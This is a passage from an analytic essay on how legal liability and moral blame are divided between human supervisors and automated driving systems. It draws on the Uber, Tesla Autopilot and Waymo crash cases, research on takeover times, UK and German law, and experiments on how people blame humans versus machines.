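Prosecutors charged the person supervising the car but not Uber. A prosecutor from another county, Polk (2019), reviewed the evidence because the local office had previously worked with Uber. Her one-page letter concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or that a crime would be too hard to prove. She also asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night", which is another question about the human counterfactual.

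Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she accepted three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, her offense was a felony that could become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided how much responsibility the company bore.

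### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the responsibility for a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

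In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He was speeding, he ran a stop sign, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways:

- It let McGee use the system on a road that it wasn't suited to.
- It checked his attention only through his hands on the wheel, without a camera.
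- Its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane, so it ignored an SUV parked off the road.

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Tesla emphasized McGee's admission that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. But this shows only that his inattention was a but-for cause of the crash. A crash can have several such causes, and a camera that detected him looking away might also have prevented this one.

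Tesla had a better argument about causation. The plaintiffs had to show that a different design would have changed the outcome, even with a driver pressing the accelerator. Tesla said that their experts offered only speculation, and that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Those tests are strong evidence about emergency braking but much weaker evidence about the other two theories, because they can't show how McGee would have behaved. If Autopilot had refused to run on that road, he might have left the phone on the floor or reached for it anyway.

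The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which together are Tesla's 33% share of total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the total losses, although the jury assigned it only a third of the responsibility.

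Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victims in this case were third parties. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the people suing included a driver who had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla. The difference probably matters because a jury can blame a crash on an owner who agreed to supervise the car, and Benavides and Angulo had made no such agreement.

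The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Business groups support Tesla, including the US Chamber of Commerce, which filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* jointly with three other organizations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes to about $170 million.

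The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A reversal on the punitive damages alone would leave in place the 33% share, which is the more useful guide to how juries may treat supervised automation.

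### Mountain View, 2018

Vasquez and McGee did too little to prevent a crash, while the Waymo test driver in Mountain View may have done too much when he steered away from a merging car and into the path of a motorcycle. Uber had a similar but less serious case before the Tempe crash, when one of its operators took control, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

Waymo gave two accounts of the Mountain View takeover, and they differ in a way that could matter in court. In California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, which Waymo signed 13 days after the collision, the other car was changing lanes to get around a box truck, and the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution". In Waymo's public post, the other car moved "abruptly" and the test driver reacted to what he thought would be a collision. The public version helps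 the test driver more because it describes a sudden emergency. Someone who changes lanes as a precaution has less excuse for not checking the lane first.

The post mentions a simulation, but the form does not. Waymo claims that its system would have avoided a collision. Its claim that the car would not have hit the motorcycle is easy to believe without a simulator, because the motorcycle was in the next lane and Waymo says the car would have stayed in its own. The claim that the car would also have avoided the merging vehicle deserves less weight, because it depends on how soon the system would have slowed and what the merging motorist would have done next. Waymo published no data on either.

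The claim is mainly of commercial value to Waymo because it makes the product look good. Waymo had no duty to publish a simulation that ended badly, so we can't assume this one is typical of its takeovers. But the claim does little to protect Waymo from liability to the motorcyclist. Employers generally have to pay for injuries that their employees carelessly cause at work, and Waymo conceded in its post that the test driver's response "contributed" to the collision. A simulation in which the software avoids the collision makes it easier to show that the employee's steering was a but-for cause.

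A court should still want much more than a blog post. In the Benavides case, Tesla cited a ruling that excluded a crash expert who couldn't explain how he had tested his theory. The same standard would exclude Waymo's simulation unless the company produced the logs, the software version and its assumptions about the other motorist, and let the other side's expert vary those assumptions. If the simulation still produced a collision only under far-fetched assumptions, the claim would deserve a lot of weight even though it came from Waymo.

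Even a sound simulation would not rule out every claim against Waymo. The test driver had to decide without knowing that the software had detected both vehicles. If a display could have shown him this in time, the motorcyclist might argue that Waymo should have provided one.

### How quickly can people take over?

The law compares a supervisor with a reasonable person, so liability depends partly on what reasonable people can do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they request a takeover. Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

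One analysis in the review covers 520 cases from the research literature. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers had a mean of 1.14 seconds. The drivers in the second set were probably test drivers who expected trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner can take over.

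An average response time also doesn't show how many drivers respond much more slowly. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of about one second. If those times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 30% of the drivers in light traffic and 6% in heavy traffic would have responded within two seconds.

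A supervisor can respond within two seconds and still crash. In the earlier calculation, the car was also two seconds from the stopped truck, and braking had to begin within 0.75 seconds to avoid a crash. Someone who braked fully after 1.14 seconds, the manufacturers' average, would hit the truck at about 25 mph. Someone who took 2.72 seconds would hit it at full speed.

People who are already watching the road can do better, because they don't have to wait for a request. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of owners using driver assistance, the driver began to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. But where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

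When an automated system fails silently, making a mistake without warning anyone, only the person supervising it can prevent a crash. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 people in a driving simulator that steered toward a motorcyclist once in every automated trial. In one mode, the person and the system both applied force to the steering wheel, while in the other, the system gave way when the person turned the wheel hard enough. Participants felt less in control when the automation resisted them, and the more their steering conflicted with the system's, the less they felt that the car understood them. If a car resists its supervisor's steering, a late or clumsy intervention may be partly the manufacturer's fault.

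The experiment is less informative about whether people catch silent failures in ordinary use, because the researchers warned participants to expect errors, each trial lasted under two minutes, and total driving time was about 14 minutes. An owner may drive for months before the system makes a serious error, then have a second or two to notice it.

The law's demands on supervisors are least realistic during long periods of monitoring. NTSB reviewed research from aviation, shipping and industrial control and found that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. It therefore treated Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Complacency explains a wandering mind better than a video that ran for the entire trip. A fair standard would treat a lapse that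 most people would have after an hour more leniently than a decision to watch something else, and would require the company to plan for both.

### Who should answer for a two-second warning?

Suppose the car approaching the truck issues a takeover request only two seconds before impact. The person in the driver's seat brakes after 1.5 seconds, which is quick, but the car still hits the truck at 35 mph. Liability depends heavily on whether that person was supposed to be watching the road. Under driver assistance, the request changes little, because the person should have seen the truck without it. At Level 3, the person was allowed to look away until the car issued the request.

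Carmakers commonly argue that the human is fully responsible whenever a system needs supervision. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong under existing American law, and also bad policy. Carmakers encourage drivers to trust the automation, and that trust slows drivers' reactions. She wants courts to treat the human and the car as a single collaborative system and divide liability between them. She also argues that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

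When a car gives only a two-second warning, the maker is clearly better placed than the supervisor to prevent the crash. It can make every car in the fleet warn earlier with one software update, while holding supervisors liable won't give them faster reflexes. The Benavides jury divided liability between the maker and the driver, as Robertson expected, but it assigned the larger share to McGee, the driver, whereas she predicted that makers would often bear the primary liability. Her approach can fit the facts of each crash, but it leaves the supervisor and the maker uncertain of their liability until a jury decides.

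*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a state law that would reduce uncertainty about liability by recognizing four operating modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The law would also set rules for when the main responsibility passes from the machine to the human. A separate testing mode is sensible because an employee watching a prototype is in a different position from a customer.

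In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A jury could find it negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. Under their proposal, the law could not treat the human as contributorily negligent (partly to blame through their own carelessness) for a period after a handover to the human begins.

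If the car was in autonomous mode and the protected period was longer than two seconds, the person who braked after 1.5 seconds would not be to blame. An attentive driver would have braked for the truck much earlier, so the Computer Driver would be negligent. In supervisory mode the human would have a weaker defense, because they already had a duty to watch before the warning.

A legislature that set the protected period at the average of 2.72 seconds would expose many ordinary people to blame for being slower than average. Liang and colleagues warn that requests that come too early can seem like false alarms. That is a reason to limit how early the car asks, but it doesn't justify shortening the person's legal protection. A long protected period also needs an exception for reckless acts. Otherwise someone who swerved into a motorcyclist without looking could escape blame because the car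 had just asked for help.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls a person who sits at the controls while an authorized self-driving feature drives the "user-in-charge". That person generally can't commit an offense through the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle demands a takeover, this immunity can end only after a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely during that period, and must cope safely if the person doesn't respond.

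A car that asks for help two seconds before hitting a truck fails those requirements. A user-in-charge who does nothing should therefore be safe from prosecution, and the regulator can act against the company behind the system. Awkwardly, someone who grabs the wheel to help has less clear protection, because a person controlling the vehicle is no longer a user-in-charge. A conviction for braking too late still seems unlikely, since a court would have to ask what a careful and competent driver could have done from that position.

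The immunity covers only criminal liability. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

German law separates the victim's compensation from the question of fault more completely. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, explain that Germany kept strict liability for vehicle owners when it legalized highly automated driving in 2017, and raised the limits on what they may have to pay. Under strict liability, the owner pays, in practice through an insurer, even if they did nothing wrong. The owner would have to compensate an injured person in the truck whether the warning came two or twenty seconds before the impact.

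The two seconds matter when the insurer tries to recover its money from the maker. German law requires the person at the wheel to take over without undue delay when the system asks, and it would be hard to argue that 1.5 seconds is an undue delay. The insurer would have a good argument that the late request was a defect. Rules in the Chinese city of Shenzhen are harsher on the driver, who, Roussou and colleagues report, has to pay compensation at Levels 3 and 4 even if the vehicle was at fault.

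Germany also requires cars to store data when the driving mode changes or the system requests a takeover. This data would show that the warning came only two seconds before the crash, which an American plaintiff might struggle to prove. But a record of only modes and requests could mislead a court. People often start braking or steering before the system switches off, so a driver who reacted almost at once could appear to have waited until it did. The data should therefore include the use of the pedals and steering wheel as well.

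## How do people divide credit and blame between supervisor and machine?

Courts usually require an injury before they hold anyone responsible, but people can still blame a company whose car nearly hit a truck, or praise the supervisor who braked. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a near-disaster deserves as much blame as a disaster. Psychologists have tested how people divide blame between humans and machines, but nearly always with stories in which a crash happened.

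### One mistake, two endings

Suppose two cars with identical software drive toward identical stopped trucks, and neither starts to brake. One supervisor is watching the road and stops the car in time. The other happens to sneeze, and the car hits the truck and injures somebody. The software made the same mistake both times, but most people would be much angrier about the second mistake.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel began with the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control, then pointed out how often we ignore it. A driver who neglects his brakes will blame himself for a death if he kills a child who runs into the road, but only for neglecting his brakes if no child appears. He behaved the same way in both cases and had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

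Anyone who takes the principle seriously should judge the risk, not the result, and this is clearly the right way to judge the software. A defect is part of the design before anyone touches the brake, so the quality of the code is the same whether the supervisor reacts quickly or sneezes at the wrong moment.

Results still affect what people owe each other. Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Similarly, the company whose car hit the truck owes the injured person help, an apology and probably money, while the other company owes nothing comparable. This moral difference between the companies gives no reason to think that their software differs.

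A crash can also be evidence that a car is less safe. If we knew only that one of two cars had crashed, it would be sensible to trust that car less. Once the logs show that both cars made the same mistake, there is little reason left to do so.

Companies are harder to judge, because a rescue isn't pure luck if the company arranged for it. A company that trains its supervisors and limits their hours exposes the public to less danger than one that puts an exhausted person in the seat, even if the software is equally bad. It deserves some credit when its supervisor brakes in time, but the credit is for how it runs its tests. Nagel also wrote about luck in the situations people face. A car whose route never includes a stopped truck may have the same flaw as one whose route does, but attract no blame.

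### A score for responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to put numbers on responsibility for an outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one person's action. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive until five other voters switch sides, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each of those six voters scores 1. Anyone whose action was not a cause scores 0.

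Now suppose the supervisor and the software could each have stopped the car, but neither braked and the car hit the truck. If the supervisor had braked, the crash would have been avoided with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and the supervisor scores 1 ÷ (0 + 1) = 1. The same calculation gives the software 1. Each scores 1 rather than a half because the scores aren't shares and don't have to add up to 1, so they would be little help to a jury that has to divide a sum of money.

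The scores for a successful stop are different:

| What happened | Supervisor | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Neither braked, and the car crashed | 1 for the crash | 1 for the crash |
| The supervisor braked, and the software would not have | 1 for the safe stop | 0 for the safe stop |
| The supervisor braked first, and the software would have braked in time | 1/2 for the safe stop | 0 for the safe stop |

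The last row follows Chockler and Halpern's treatment of two people who throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, and the second would have done so a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give the first thrower a responsibility of 1/2 and the second 0.

The supervisor's credit depends on whether the software would have crashed. If a replay gives a 30% chance that it would have, the supervisor's expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65.

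When the supervisor prevents a crash, the software's score for that crash is 0, because nothing can cause an event that didn't happen. To criticize the software, we have to score it for something that did happen, such as the car still travelling at full speed 40 meters from the truck.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which handles moral luck better. It is the responsibility a person could have expected to bear, given what they knew (or should have known) before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same reasoning, a company that sends out ten cars with the same flaw, expecting one to hit something, deserves equal blame for each car, whether or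 not it hits something. The definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so they don't settle who is morally in the wrong.

People's intuitions seem to match the responsibility score to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, cites an experiment in which this score predicted judgments about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. But people often judge humans and machines differently, and the score doesn't account for that.

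### Who gets the blame after a crash

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; revised journal version 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Cars with shared control had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the backup did nothing. When a human and a machine shared the car, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. Whether the human was the main driver or the backup made no clear difference. A second study, with 382 people, found a gap of about 13 points.

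A machine that was the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine, but only 57 when its backup was a human. In both stories the machine made the same error and the backup failed in the same way, so the lower score must come from having a human to blame.

The pattern changed when only one driver made a mistake. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants in the first study gave the backup about 63 points more blame than the main driver, and blame did not differ significantly between humans and machines. If Waymo's account is right, the Mountain View motorcycle collision resembles these stories, and most people would probably blame the test driver.

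The extra blame for humans also disappeared in a third study, where 586 people read about drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Perhaps people think differently about a dilemma than about a simple failure to brake. The project eventually grew to 5,000 respondents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

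Blaming the human more isn't necessarily unfair, since the human may have been better placed to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take the driver's ability to prevent the crash into account. In their stories, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails and the car crashes. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions, in which the driver was paying attention, briefly or deeply absorbed in the car's entertainment system, or briefly or deeply lost in thought.

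Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver. In the researchers' model, participants blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered as on those who had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news.

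It can be fair to blame a driver who loses the ability to act by drinking or reading the news, though it is less fair when the driver's mind wanders after long supervision. But losing the ability to act doesn't explain why participants also put most of the responsibility on a driver who was watching the road and had almost no time to react.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied crashes that happened after a car's software had handed control to the driver. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 crash reports and rated each from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), with an average of 12.5. A second group of thirty compared the driver with the AI's developers and averaged 12.5, and a third compared the driver with the company that made the AI and averaged 15.4. Another group of 35 gave similar answers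 whether asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability.

These numbers don't prove a bias against humans. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver made sense. There was also no comparison version in which one human handed the wheel to another.

Avery's second experiment did include that comparison, though it concerned a court. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a man whose case would normally have called for about $5,000, and the judge agreed. The 130 participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human. The average rating was 38 with an AI adviser and 47 with a human one, on a scale where 50 meant that judge and adviser were equally at fault and lower numbers put more of the fault on the judge.

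In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read an explanation of how handoffs make people likely to fail. They averaged 49, compared with 38 for the others. This suggests that jury instructions could reduce the effect, but the explanation was quite one-sided, and Avery didn't test it on car crashes.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such cases "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which a faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect and the pilots made a series of fatal errors. Avery finds the idea compelling but calls Elish's evidence anecdotal.

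The experiments on shared errors and sudden takeovers support her, and so does research outside driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. The studies involved harmful mistakes in a bank's loan decisions, where it was unclear which of two teammates was at fault. People held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to decide, which seems to explain much of the effect.

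Other results limit how far the idea applies. Awad and colleagues found that people did not give humans extra blame when only one driver erred. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently, in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

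This fits the other findings better than it first appears to, because when the human's job is to supervise, every machine error that causes harm can also look like a human failure to correct it. The human has then also broken a norm, so crashes with only one party at fault become rare. The moral crumple zone may therefore come more from the job of supervising than from a general prejudice in favor of machines.

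Supervisors themselves don't always accept the blame. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone and had a few seconds to choose an action in each of ten emergencies. An AI let some people choose from all six possible actions, and others from only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with just one action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

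The result concerns what supervisors feel, so it doesn't contradict Elish, who wrote about what others think of them. It does suggest a danger for vehicle design. Giving a remote operator two buttons instead of one might be enough to make them feel responsible, even if neither button helps much.

Real cases are limited evidence that human supervisors take blame that belongs to companies. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, and prosecutors charged Uber's operator but not Uber. But phones had distracted both people, and we can't tell whether either took too much blame without knowing how much they deserved.

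### Who gets credit when nothing happens?

All these experiments are about harm. It is much harder to find one in which a human rescues the machine and participants then judge both. Even in the drone study, where people resolved many emergencies, the questions about responsibility came only after the final crash.

*The Blame Game*, by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, came somewhat closer. Its 206 participants read 18 stories about traffic incidents ranging from near misses to accidents. But either a human driver or an automated system controlled the vehicle, so the stories didn't test how people divide credit between a system and the supervisor who corrects it.

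*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports the closest experiment, though it reverses the roles, so that the human drives and the AI assists. In its scenario, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with the right of way. An AI assistant can warn the driver by voice or by shaking the steering wheel. Some of the 746 participants read that the cars crashed, and others read that the driver avoided a crash. They then rated how far they agreed that each party was responsible, from −100 to 100.

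Participants gave the assistant much more credit for safe outcomes than blame for crashes, although they described it as a tool. When the assistant was active, its average responsibility rating was 86 points higher if there was no crash than if there was one, while the driver's rating barely changed. After a safe outcome, participants held the assistant and the driver about equally responsible, and rated the driver 43 points lower than when the assistant was switched off.

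The researchers recruited readers of the crash and safe-outcome versions separately, so the two groups may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points. Together with the experiments on shared errors, the gap suggests that a maker could benefit twice, because its software shares the credit when things go well and the human takes most of the blame when they don't.

Supervisors who prevent crashes may not get the same generous credit as the assistant. People might admire the supervisor's reflexes, or they might think braking was just part of the job. An experiment could test this by telling one group that the software was about to hit a truck, another that it was about to stop the vehicle, and a third nothing about what it would have done.

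Organizations may not notice that there is anything to credit or blame. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near miss, where luck prevented failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options because the situation felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

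The same thing could happen in a test fleet. After 200 successful stops behind parked trucks, a manager may remember that nobody got hurt but forget that a human stepped in each time.

These findings apply only by analogy, because a supervisor's braking isn't luck in the way a lucky break on a space mission is. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) explicitly exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis, and they find that some near misses make people complacent while others push them to act. A supervisor's sudden braking might do either, since it shows both that the software failed and that the safeguard worked.

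### Measuring the human's share

Experiments show what people think of a supervisor, but not what the supervisor contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the human's causal share, averaged over many uses of a system. It relies on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is 0 when something is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss:

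human's share = uncertainty about the final action once we know the machine's information and choice ÷ total uncertainty about the final action

The human's share is 0 if the machine's part always determines what happens, and 1 if knowing the machine's part doesn't help predict what happens. They prefer this measure to the 1 ÷ (N + 1) score, which applies to one event whose facts are known, because designers need an average over many uncertain events.

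Suppose a supervised car has 1,000 encounters and has to brake in 500 of them to avoid a crash. The software brakes in 490 of those, the supervisor brakes in the other ten, and neither brakes unnecessarily. The total uncertainty about whether the car brakes is 1 bit, and about 0.07 bits remain once we know what the software chose. The supervisor's share is therefore about 7%, even though the supervisor prevented every crash that the software would have had.

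Suppose the software brakes correctly all 500 times, and a nervous supervisor also brakes in ten of the encounters where there is no danger. The share is again about 7%. The measure shows how much the human changes what the car does, but not whether the changes help. Crediting a supervisor with preventing crashes also requires working out what each intervention prevented.

For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. In their example, a warning system reports a problem that would be 72% likely based on the warning alone, but only 1% likely based on what the human saw. Combining both gives 8%, much closer to the human's estimate, so the human's share is 79%. A supervisor who brakes because the truck is plainly visible,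 while the car's display shows a clear road, would probably have a high share too.

The other measure rates how reasonable the action was given what the human knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. In the same example, the human ignores the warning and there turns out to be a problem. The decision still gets the top score of 1, because the warning had only an 8% chance of being right and ignoring it was the better choice.

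This score could also give a supervisor credit. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the car will hit the truck, and that a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, waiting has an expected harm of 30 and braking has an expected harm of at most 1. Braking scores 1 and waiting scores almost 0. The score for braking stays at 1 even if a replay later shows that the software would have stopped by itself. An employer could therefore praise a sensible stop on the day it happens, without waiting for a simulation, though the score would not measure how many crashes the supervisor had prevented.

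The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. The formula takes exponentials of the penalties, so the scores depend on the units. If the company counts a crash as 1 and a needless stop as 0.01, the crash is still 100 times as bad, but waiting now scores about 0.75, which would make a supervisor who watched the car approach the truck look fairly reasonable.
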